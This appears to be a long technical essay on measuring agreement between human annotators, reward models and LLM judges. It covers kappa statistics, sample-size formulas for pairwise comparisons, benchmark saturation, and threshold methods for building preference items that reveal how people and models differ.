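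Some of that increase occurs because the same three people chose and labelled the pairs, the problem described earlier for items with unanimous annotators. If a fourth person labelled the remaining pairs, the ceiling would be 86.4%. Evaluators should report both the score and the share of pairs they removed.

### Decisive models and divided people

Annotators disagree on many pairs in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with each annotator's judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

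The researchers sorted the causes of this disagreement into ten categories and found that factors such as an ambiguous request or the answer's length or complexity influenced more than 75% of cases, so most of the disagreement did not come from carelessness. For example, one person wanted a 53-word reply about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and another preferred the 356-word version.

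The reward models did not reflect these divisions among annotators. One, trained on the average of annotators' 1-to-5 scores, gave the two answers rewards that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The difference was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. A language-model judge behaved similarly on MultiPref, declaring a winner in 73.1% of the pairs with high agreement and 73.8% of the divided ones.

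Accuracy did not reveal this problem. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. It matched 66.4% of all the individual labels in MultiPref, and a standard model matched 66.3%. But the new model was better at identifying the pairs that strongly divided people. It scored 0.615 and the standard model scored 0.458, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

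Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the leading reward models of its time, agreed with 65.1% of MultiPref labels. Without knowing the ceiling for these labels, it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to model error. The score would be poor if the ceiling were 90% and excellent if it were 68%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests with model judges use only pairs on which people largely agree, because when people disagree, the judge can score a model lower for following a reasonable policy. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that refuses borderline requests would therefore lose points for a choice that many people support.

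This is a good reason to leave contested pairs out of a capability score, but not out of the whole evaluation. A benchmark without them cannot detect a reward model that favors one response where people are divided. The earlier calculation showed that training can amplify this tendency. Evaluators can measure accuracy on the pairs people agree on and check whether the model's confidence falls on the contested ones. The experiments used models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but accuracy has the same limits as a score for any model.

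### Does kappa solve the problem?

When a judge decides whether single answers are acceptable, almost all of them may pass, and raw agreement will then be high whatever the judge does. Suppose two raters each accept 95 of 100 answers but never reject the same one. They agree on 90 answers. Many researchers instead report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

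$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater accepted answers at random at their usual rate. Two raters who each accept 95% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The argument for kappa is that this low value is correct. Raters check answers to find the bad ones, and these two did not agree on a single bad answer. They agreed 90% of the time only because both accepted most answers.

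Critics object that kappa also depends on how common bad answers are, so it can differ between datasets even when raters are equally careful. If two raters each misjudge a random 5% of answers, independently of each other, they agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of how many are bad. Kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are bad, but only 0.45 if 5% are. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. In the first example, each rejection the raters had in common would have raised kappa by 0.21.

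Defenders of kappa can reply that the lower value reflects a real difference in how far the ratings can be trusted. When only 5% of answers are bad, half of the answers that such a rater rejects are good, so the rejections are much less reliable than on the balanced set. Kappa then describes reasonably well how useful the ratings are on that dataset, but it is misleading when used to compare raters who worked on different datasets.

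Two proposed alternatives are less sensitive to the mix. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is $2P_o-1$. AC1, introduced by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses a formula for chance agreement that gives a small value when nearly all ratings are the same. The table compares them in the original example and in one where a human rejects five answers and a judge accepts every answer.

| Measure | Two raters reject five different answers each | Judge accepts everything, human rejects five |
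|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0 |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on rejections | 0 | 0 |

Both alternatives are higher for the judge that never rejects anything, which is a serious weakness if the judge is supposed to catch bad answers. The last row is twice the number of answers that both sides rejected, divided by their total number of rejections. Reporting it beside the equivalent figure for acceptances is clearer than choosing one overall coefficient, because it shows whether the two sides agree on acceptances, rejections or both.

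Pairwise benchmarks can avoid most of this problem by randomising the order of the two answers. The first answer is then the better one half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. At that level, 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Low kappas on such data usually have a different cause. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a weighting that penalises large differences more than small ones. These values are low mainly because the annotators often wanted different things.

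### How many judgements separate two models?

As models improve, the differences between the best ones tend to shrink, and smaller differences take far more human judgements to detect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' answers. The preference margin is $\delta=p-0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the second model's answer.

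With $n$ independent judgements, the observed share has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$ when preferences are nearly even. A test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires the margin to be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

If people prefer one model 60% of the time, the test needs about 263 judgements. At 55% it needs about 1,050, and at 51% about 26,000. These counts exclude ties, so an evaluation with many ties needs more judgements.

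Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers to their own prompts, and to MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts. In the Arena data, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 clear judgements each.

| Comparison | Preference margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, median pair | 0.321 | 26 |
| Arena, pair at the 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 |
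| Arena, typical near-tie | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench, median pair | 0.285 | 32 |
| MT-Bench, pair at the 10th percentile | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| MT-Bench, typical near-tie | 0.037 | 1,878 |

A near-tie here has a margin of 0.10 or less. Six of the 34 Arena pairs and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near-ties, so these rows rest on very few cases. In datasets outside chat, 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of those between coding models were also near-ties.

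The evidence is mixed for Lee's argument that a fixed set of prompts produces larger preference margins and makes differences easier to detect. For model pairs that appeared in both datasets, preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena, where the variance was about 1.5 times as large. But in every row of the table, the margin is smaller on MT-Bench. Fewer kinds of prompt can make results more consistent without making the models easier to tell apart.

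Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies that a full test needs about 731. That estimate is very uncertain because the pilot win rate has a standard error of seven points. The full test would need only about 156 judgements if the true win rate were 63%, but far more than 731 if it were 51%. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that would matter and make the test large enough to detect it.

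The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.001, perhaps because the voters come from one community with similar tastes, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000. No number of votes would then give a 90% chance of detecting a margin of 0.05. Lee found almost no extra correlation among votes on the same prompt, but that check would not detect tastes that all the voters share.

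To show that two models are equally good, an evaluator would need an equivalence test of the kind described earlier.

### Judges near the top of a rating scale

When a judge gives most answers 4 or 5 out of 5, any disturbance can appear to lower scores, because they have little room to rise. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether this lack of room explained an effect they had found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

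Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.03. The study counted a rating of at least 4 as acceptance, so Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

To test the ceiling explanation, the researchers compared the drop with the distance between the normal rating and 5 for each combination of model and text. Before adjustment, the drop was larger near the top. For each additional point of distance, the change in rating was 0.21 points less negative (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41). After they adjusted for the model and the type of text, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.05 to 0.65). The adjusted relationship between distance and the absolute size of the change was close to zero.

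They also looked separately at the 60 combinations with a normal rating of at least 3 and below 4.5, which had some room to move up as well as down. Ratings still fell in 50 of them, by 0.23 points on average. This evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that the ceiling is not a sufficient explanation, but the adjusted estimate is too imprecise to rule out a smaller contribution from it. A stronger test would use earlier scores above a judge's normal rating, because ratings should then rise if anchoring is the explanation.

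In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories instead of rating them on a scale. An earlier classifier had labelled all 219 messages correctly. When the prompt included a wrong label as the previous judgement, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. A ceiling on ratings cannot explain that drop, because the categories have no top end.

The study also shows that identical top scores can hide uncertainty. GPT-4.1 rated one creative text 100 times without an earlier score and gave it 5 every time, even though it assigned a probability of about 7% to the digit 4 when producing the score. The ratings didn't reflect this uncertainty because they were generated at temperature zero.

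### When the text limits the prediction

A judge's accuracy can also level off because its input does not contain the answer. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used 9,961 surveys in which baseball fans rated their experience at a game from 0 to 10 and wrote about it. GPT models predicted each rating from the text alone. GPT-4.1 was within one point 67% of the time with a simple prompt and 69% with a more detailed one. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 67% with the detailed prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 61%.

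The type of text mattered far more. The best combination of model and prompt predicted ratings to within one point for 86% of the texts that contained only positive keywords, compared with 44% of those with only negative ones. Of the predictions that were off by more than one point, 86% were too low, often because a fan had complained about queues or parking but enjoyed the day. One fan who described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor rated the experience 8, while the model predicted 4.

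The researchers attribute the remaining gap mainly to the text not showing how much weight a fan gave to each good or bad moment. This missing information limits how accurate any prediction can be. If fans who write "great time" are split between ratings of 8, 9 and 10, no reader can predict all of their ratings exactly.

The results do not show that 69% is near the limit. The models' predictions were about one point too low on average, and an evaluator could correct at least part of this consistent error without new information. Fans who write only positive things also tend to give high ratings, which makes their ratings easier to guess. Asking people to predict the ratings from the same texts would give a better estimate of how much information the texts contain.

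Agreement within one point makes the models look less informative than they are because the ratings are so skewed. About two-thirds of fans gave ratings of 8, 9 or 10, so a judge that ignored the text and always answered 9 would have been within one point about 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1-mini. But no fixed rating would have had an average error below 1.9 points, and the best model's average error was 1.2, so the models clearly got some information from the text.

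The opposite mistake is also possible, where ratings look right overall but are wrong for individual items. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 programmers to compare 2,944 pairs of working code snippets on a six-point scale. Most of the five models tested on the same task chose the ends of the scale far more often than people did. GPT-5-mini was the exception, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.12 overall and only 0.04 on readability questions.

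On individual pairs, however, GPT-5-mini's rating was 1.85 points from the average of the three experts, while two experts differed from each other by 1.74 points on average. This comparison understates how far the model is from human agreement, because an average of three people's ratings varies less than one person's rating. A fourth expert would probably have been only about 1.4 points from that average. The JSD compares ratings pooled over all the pairs, so its low value shows that GPT-5-mini used each point on the scale about as often as people did, but not that it gave the same ratings to the same code.

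### Are reward-model benchmarks saturated?

RewardBench, a widely used 2024 test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, is close to saturated in its easiest part. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists average scores for 11 reward models and judges, ranging from 86.7% to 93.6%, with nine above 89%. On ordinary chat questions, all 11 scored between 94.1% and 98.9%. The harder chat questions still separated them, with scores from 76.1% to 89.7%. Most of these figures come from an earlier paper, so they describe models from 2024 better than current ones.

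*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model must find one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.1% on the original benchmark and 73.1% on the new one.

Some of that 20-point drop comes from the format. If a model picks the right answer in 93.1% of two-way comparisons and its errors are independent, it will rank that answer above all three wrong answers 80.7% of the time. The format alone would then account for about 12 points, even if the material were no harder. Errors on the same prompt are probably related, so the format likely contributes less than that.

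The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%, but this figure combines areas at very different stages.

| Area of RewardBench 2 | Score of the best overall model | What the area tests |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 98.4 | Choosing an answer that stays on topic |
| Safety | 96.7 | Refusing or complying appropriately |
| Factuality | 84.6 | Noticing factual errors |
| Ties | 81.2 | Not strongly preferring one of several correct answers |
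| Math | 77.6 | Finding the correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | Checking exact requirements, such as avoiding a letter |

Scores on Focus and Safety were already near their maximum when the benchmark appeared, while scores on precise instruction following could still improve substantially. A developer comparing strong reward models would therefore learn more from the separate scores than from the average.

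Most areas of RewardBench 2 test whether an answer is correct, so divided preferences limit scores less there, but a high score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles contested preferences. The Ties area comes closest to testing whether a reward model favours one answer without good reason. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the model should rank every correct colour above any wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test judges but leaves out the Ties area because it does not fit a format with exactly one best answer.

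Saturation is common among language-model benchmarks generally. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Of the 60 benchmarks it examined, it rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, and older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

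The saturation index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then calculates $e^{-R^2}$. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The standard error is deliberately large because the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The top five models on RewardBench 2 scored from 84.1% to 79.5%, which gives an index of roughly 0.73, or high saturation. If the formula used the actual number of questions, the index would be almost zero.

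Akhtar and colleagues checked this by using the full number of questions in the formula. The ranking of benchmarks changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also does not measure how close scores are to a maximum, so it can be high when all models do equally badly. It is useful for comparing benchmarks with one another, but the figure of 29 out of 60 should not be taken too literally.

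Even when a benchmark separates reward models, the difference may not affect the language models that developers train with them. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their performance in two practical uses. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to a question, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. It mattered more whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same base model. When they didn't, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model.

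## How can items be built that reveal differences a saturated item hides?

An evaluator can reveal these differences by changing the options until the choice between them is close. The most useful approach is to vary one quantity in steps, such as the number of lives each option saves, and compare the values at which people and the model switch from one option to the other. Other methods get more information from an existing item, but each adds assumptions or sources of error.

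### How much does one answer reveal?

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, explains an answer by the respondent's position on a scale and by a property of the item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model, for language models that answer benchmark questions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta+\beta$$

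There, $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's overall performance and $\beta$ is how easy the question is. For a preference item about saving lives, $\theta$ could be how far a respondent leans towards saving more people, and $\beta$ how strongly the numbers in the item favour doing so. The latent preference gap is $\theta + \beta$.

The information that one answer gives about $\theta$ is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. In this model, the slope and the variance are both $p(1-p)$, so the information is

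$$I=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

| Share choosing the popular option | Information per answer | Items needed to equal one evenly split item | Standard error of $\theta$ from 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | about 5 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 25 | 1.01 |

An item can be informative about one respondent and saturated for another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the most informative half of the questions in an arithmetic benchmark, once for models one unit below median ability and once for models one unit above. Under a version of item response theory in which some items separate respondents more sharply than others, the average overlap (the questions in both selections divided by those in either) was 0.232, compared with about 0.33 for two halves picked at random. Most of the questions selected for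 weaker models were therefore not selected for stronger ones.

If people split evenly on an item and a model always gives the same answer, the item shows that they differ but not by how much. The evaluator needs a range of items, some that are close choices for people and some that are close choices for the model.

### Finding the point where choices switch

The threshold method produces such a range in four steps:

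1. Choose one quantity that should affect the decision, and keep the rest of the item the same.
2. Ask people and the model about several values of it, from one where nearly all answers favour the first option to one where nearly all favour the second.
3. Fit a curve to each side's shares and find the value at which it crosses 50%. This is the threshold.
4. Compare the two thresholds, with a confidence interval for the difference.

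Suppose each item offers a choice between saving a larger group in one country and a smaller group in another. Let $x$ be the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the groups, so that $x$ rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. The probability of choosing the larger group is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x-t)}}$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $s$ is the steepness of the curve. In this invented example, people have $t=1$, a ratio of 2 to 1, and $s=1.5$. The model has $t=3.32$, a ratio of 10 to 1, and $s=4$.

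| Ratio of lives saved | People choosing the larger group | Model choosing the larger group | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 82% | 0.5% | 0.81 |
| 10 to 1 | 97% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 20 to 1 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 0.01 |
| 100 to 1 | 99.98% | 99.9998% | 0.0002 |

An evaluator would find almost perfect agreement by asking only about 100 to 1, and almost complete disagreement by asking only about 4 to 1. At about 26 to 1, the two curves cross and the total variation distance (TVD) is exactly zero, even though the model requires five times as many lives as people do before it favours the larger group. The thresholds, 2 for people and 10 for the model, show this difference with any set of items that covers both switches.

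The method fails if the quantity barely affects the choice. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) lists millions of human votes on a series of trolley problems. When pulling a lever would save five people and kill one, 73% voted to pull it. When it would save five and kill four, 68% still did. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 61 people killed for each one saved, which is absurd. The kind of sacrifice mattered far more. Only 38% voted to pull the lever when doing so would kill the voter instead. Evaluators should therefore report a threshold only if the answers cross 50% within the tested range.

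### Different thresholds or different steepness?

The threshold describes what a respondent prefers, while the steepness describes how consistently choices follow that preference. A share measured at only one value of $x$ cannot separate them. The human share of 82% at 4 to 1 fits both a threshold of 2 to 1 with a steepness of 1.5 and a threshold of 1 to 1 with a steepness of 0.75, because both give $s(x-t)=1.5$. Two values of $x$ are enough to solve for both unknowns, and further values show whether the curve has the right shape.

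Economists who study discrete choices know steepness as scale. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, write the choice probability as

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\alpha V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha V_j}},\qquad V_i=\beta' x_i$$

Here $x_i$ lists the features of option $i$, $\beta$ holds the weight of each feature, and $\alpha$ is the scale. We cannot separate the scale from the weights using choices alone.

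A ratio of two weights avoids this problem because the scale cancels. Economists calculate willingness to pay this way, by dividing the weight of a feature by the weight of its cost. The threshold $t$ is also a ratio, since $s(x-t)$ expands to $sx-st$, and dividing $st$ by $s$ leaves $t$. If an evaluator halves a model's sampling temperature, $s$ doubles but $t$ stays the same. Evaluators can therefore compare thresholds even when people and the model have different amounts of noise, which they could not do with latent gaps measured on a single item.

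Steepness is harder to interpret, because a population's curve can be shallow even if each person has a firm threshold. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* tries to separate variation in scale from variation in preferences, and compares its model with simpler ones on ten datasets. Hess and Rose argue that when both vary randomly between respondents, choice data cannot separate them. In their view, such models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. If they are right, a language model whose curve is steeper than the population's may still be no more consistent than an individual person.

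Their objection does not rule out estimating a scale difference between two known groups, such as people and a model, but that estimate can hide a difference in preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four features. The first group valued all four, while the second valued only two and chose more noisily. A statistical test still found no evidence against the assumption that the groups had the same relative preferences and differed only in scale ($p=0.9995$). Under that assumption, the estimated scale of the second group was 0.32 times that of the first.

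The test failed because noise made the second group's weights so imprecise that zero fitted about as well as a small positive value. In a real survey about protecting marine life, the researchers separated out 68 people who appeared to choose at random. The same test did not reject the hypothesis that they shared the others' preferences ($p=0.08$), although their estimated scale was almost zero. A uniform responder could likewise pass for a noisy version of the average person. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale and rescaled weights, which would expose a random responder. Requiring a precise estimate of each threshold is also safer than relying on a nonsignificant difference.

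Occasional slips affect the curve too. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses a common formula that allows for them:

$$p(x)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\kappa)\,F(x)$$

$F$ is the usual S-shaped curve, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are the lapse rates, which keep the share above 0% and below 100%. If 3% of respondents misread the question at the top end, the share levels off at 97%, which converts to a latent gap of about 3.5 however strong the preference is. In the paper's simulations, stronger incentives made the curve steeper and reduced lapses, while the threshold stayed close to 0.50. This supports treating them as separate quantities, at least in the symmetrical case the paper simulated.

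### A threshold study of 44 models

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study when models judge an action worthwhile. Each of its 1,880 questions describes an object or place, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to 3 for how much closer it brings the situation to normal. A humidifier in the very dry room scores 2, while an industrial dehumidifier scores −3. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of answering "yes" and called the curve's slope sensitivity and its 50% point the criterion.

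Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

On the new questions, 21 of the models that answered without extended reasoning had a well-determined threshold. For 18 of them the threshold was above zero, meaning they answered "yes" less often than the rule required. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

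A high threshold could also come from a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested this with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. If $\tau_d$ is the threshold for the decision and $b$ is the bias towards "no", the original wording gives $\tau_d+b$ and the reversed wording gives $\tau_d-b$. For a model with measured thresholds of +4 and −3, the average gives $\tau_d=0.5$ and half the difference gives $b=3.5$, so nearly all its apparent caution would come from the bias towards "no". Four of the 16 models tested showed this pattern, with biases of 3 to 4 units. The other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

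The exact thresholds are less reliable than their signs. In nine of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached 50%, so the threshold comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the observed rates. The rates also rose abruptly between scores of −1 and 0 and were nearly flat elsewhere, unlike a logistic curve. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret the thresholds only by sign and rank. The study shows how to separate a model's threshold from its consistency and word bias, but it doesn't show how close the threshold is to people's, because its reference is a rule rather than a human sample.

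### Changes that should and should not alter a choice

Reversed wording is one of several checks that compare answers across versions of an item. Some changes, such as swapping the order of two options or rephrasing a sentence, should make no difference, so any shift they cause is measurement error, even if the original version gave a near-zero divergence. These checks multiply the number of prompts. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings and both orders for every pair of items. Their 50 jokes form 1,225 pairs, so eight versions of each pair require 9,800 different prompts per model before any repetition.

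Other changes should alter the choice because they alter something people care about. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five. In the switch dilemma, where the action is diverting a trolley, 64.6% found it appropriate. In the footbridge dilemma, where the action is pushing someone in front of the trolley, 26.9% did. A model that approved 65% of the time in both dilemmas would match people on the switch dilemma but miss the 38-point drop between the two. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing the size and direction of such changes in people and models. It also found that the models it tested agreed most when a dilemma strongly suggested a numerical or harm-minimising answer, so agreement on those dilemmas is little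 evidence of agreement on harder ones.

Famous dilemmas are a weak test because models' training data probably includes discussions of them. A model's answers to a new dilemma with the same structure would be better evidence that it responds to the relevant difference.

Gu and colleagues compared models' stated principles with their choices in concrete cases. They measured the stated preferences by rephrasing each of 23 questions about principles ten times. In the concrete cases, they varied one factor at a time, such as a probability, a social cue or the role of the person deciding.

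In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also chose to swerve a self-driving car away from five pedestrians when the swerve would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues classify the last answer as a departure from the stated principle. However, the principle concerned sacrificing one life to save five, and the last case would sacrifice two. All three answers are consistent with a threshold between 2.5 and 5 lives saved per life lost. Testing more ratios would narrow down that threshold, and asking people the same questions would show whether theirs is similar.

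Changing the genders in an item can reveal a sensitivity that a single version would miss. When choosing a date for Peter, GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive candidate over the one with the higher income. When the name was Kate and the candidates were men with the same incomes and looks, it picked the one with the higher income. People might show the same shift. The study collected no human answers, so it measures how consistent a model is, not how closely it matches people.

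The average change in share was similar for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but varied by topic. On questions about reciprocity, it was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini, while on moral dilemmas it was 0.241 and 0.423. GPT-4.1 had a much higher average KL divergence (0.697 against 0.424), but this could mean only that its stated answers were more often unanimous, since KL is calculated from the same answer shares as the absolute change and rises steeply when one of them is near zero. Gu and colleagues' interpretation, that GPT-4.1's internal reasoning changed more deeply, is therefore not convincing.

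Forced choices can also exclude a model altogether. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to an average of 84% of the general questions across most topics, so the researchers could not calculate its deviation.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap between general statements and advice. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions in specific situations. To predict a model's advice, an evaluator should therefore vary the situation instead of asking about the principle in more ways.

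### More information from each answer

Asking how strongly respondents prefer an option can make a saturated item more informative. Suppose the latent gap is 3, so 95.3% choose A. A two-option answer gives 0.045 units of information. If respondents can also say whether they prefer A slightly or strongly, and half of all respondents say "strongly", the information rises to 0.26, nearly six times as much.

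This gain assumes that people and models use the words the same way. If a model answers "strongly" whenever it has any preference, the graded answer will exaggerate its difference from people without showing whether it would give up more for its choice. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how good or bad gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel. They often gave even small amounts nearly the maximum rating, so a graded scale can also saturate.

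Token probabilities offer graded data without a rating scale, but they can be noisy. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), an item-response model of cultural knowledge predicted held-out responses better when it scored each answer as right or wrong than when it used the probability assigned to each option. The researchers suggest that the option probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were correct.

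Adaptive selection reduces the number of questions needed by choosing each new item based on earlier answers. In the lives example, an evaluator could start with a range of ratios from 1:1 to 100:1 and test its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 10:1. About 97% of people choose the larger group there, so the next item would be about 3.2:1, where 73% do, and then 1.8:1, where 44% do. These three items place the human threshold between 1.8:1 and 3.2:1. A fixed set of doubling ratios would be less efficient for testing the model. The rate at which it chooses the larger group rises from 0.5% at 4:1 to almost 100% at 32:1, so only the items at 8:1 and 16:1 would help much in locating the switch.

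Items near the threshold reveal little about slips at the extremes. *ALINE* (2025), which introduces a method that learns to choose the next question, found that a common adaptive procedure, QUEST+, estimated guess and lapse rates poorly because it concentrated on the threshold and slope. An adaptive test may also give people and the model different items, so the evaluator can compare their thresholds but not their shares on each item. Including a few shared items, some of them at the extremes, solves both problems with little extra testing.

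If the data already exist, a censored-data model can make better use of unanimous answers by treating them as a limit on the latent gap instead of an exact value. After 20 identical answers, for example, the 14% upper bound on dissent corresponds to a latent gap of at least 1.8, whereas the logit formula would give infinity.

Saturated items are especially useful when they fall on opposite sides of the ratio at which the language model switches its answer. If the model never chooses the larger group at 4 to 1 and always chooses it at 20 to 1, its threshold probably lies between those ratios. If it always chooses the larger group at 20 to 1, 50 to 1 and 100 to 1, the data only show that the threshold is below 20 to 1. A censored statistical model can still produce a precise estimate in that case, but the precision would come from its assumptions about the curve.

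All of these methods assume that items differ mainly in how strongly they favour an option. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that choice shares can also depend on how hard two options are to compare. People may split evenly between two apartments because they like them equally or because each has many advantages the other lacks. Varying one number in an otherwise fixed item keeps this difficulty more constant than mixing items on different topics, but the result applies only to that kind of decision.

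### Linking human and model ratings

A latent-score model can combine many different items without a single quantity that varies between them. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer a chatbot gives has a human preference score, $Z_h$, and that a model judge's score, $Z_m$, is related to it by

$$Z_m=\beta Z_h+\gamma' X$$

$X$ lists features of the answer, such as its length, and $\gamma$ shows how much each feature shifts the judge's score relative to people's. The multiplier $\beta$ plays the role of scale. Cutoffs along each latent score turn it into a rating:

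$$P(\text{rating}\le k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k-Z)}}$$

People and the judge have separate cutoffs $c_k$, so one can be more generous with high ratings than the other without preferring different answers.

To fit the model, the researchers obtained the judge's probability for each rating, either from its token probabilities or from 50 sampled judgements. They converted these probabilities into a latent score and found the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human cutoffs that best predicted people's ratings. They tested six judges on 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features in $X$, the correction improved average accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy over the judges' raw probabilities, so part of the disagreement was in how judges used the scale.

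Adding features revealed more specific differences. On both datasets, all six judges valued longer answers less than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also valued creative or engaging answers less than people did, and bold text more. These are associations, because nobody changed the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

A judge with larger coefficients is not necessarily more biased. GPT-4.1-nano had a length coefficient of −2.05, almost four times GPT-4.1's −0.54. Its creativity coefficient was also about four times as large (−1.27 against −0.32), and its coefficient for bold text was three times as large (0.74 against 0.25). A larger multiplier $\beta$ could explain most of these differences. Dividing each coefficient by the judge's $\beta$ would express it in units of the human score and make the judges easier to compare.

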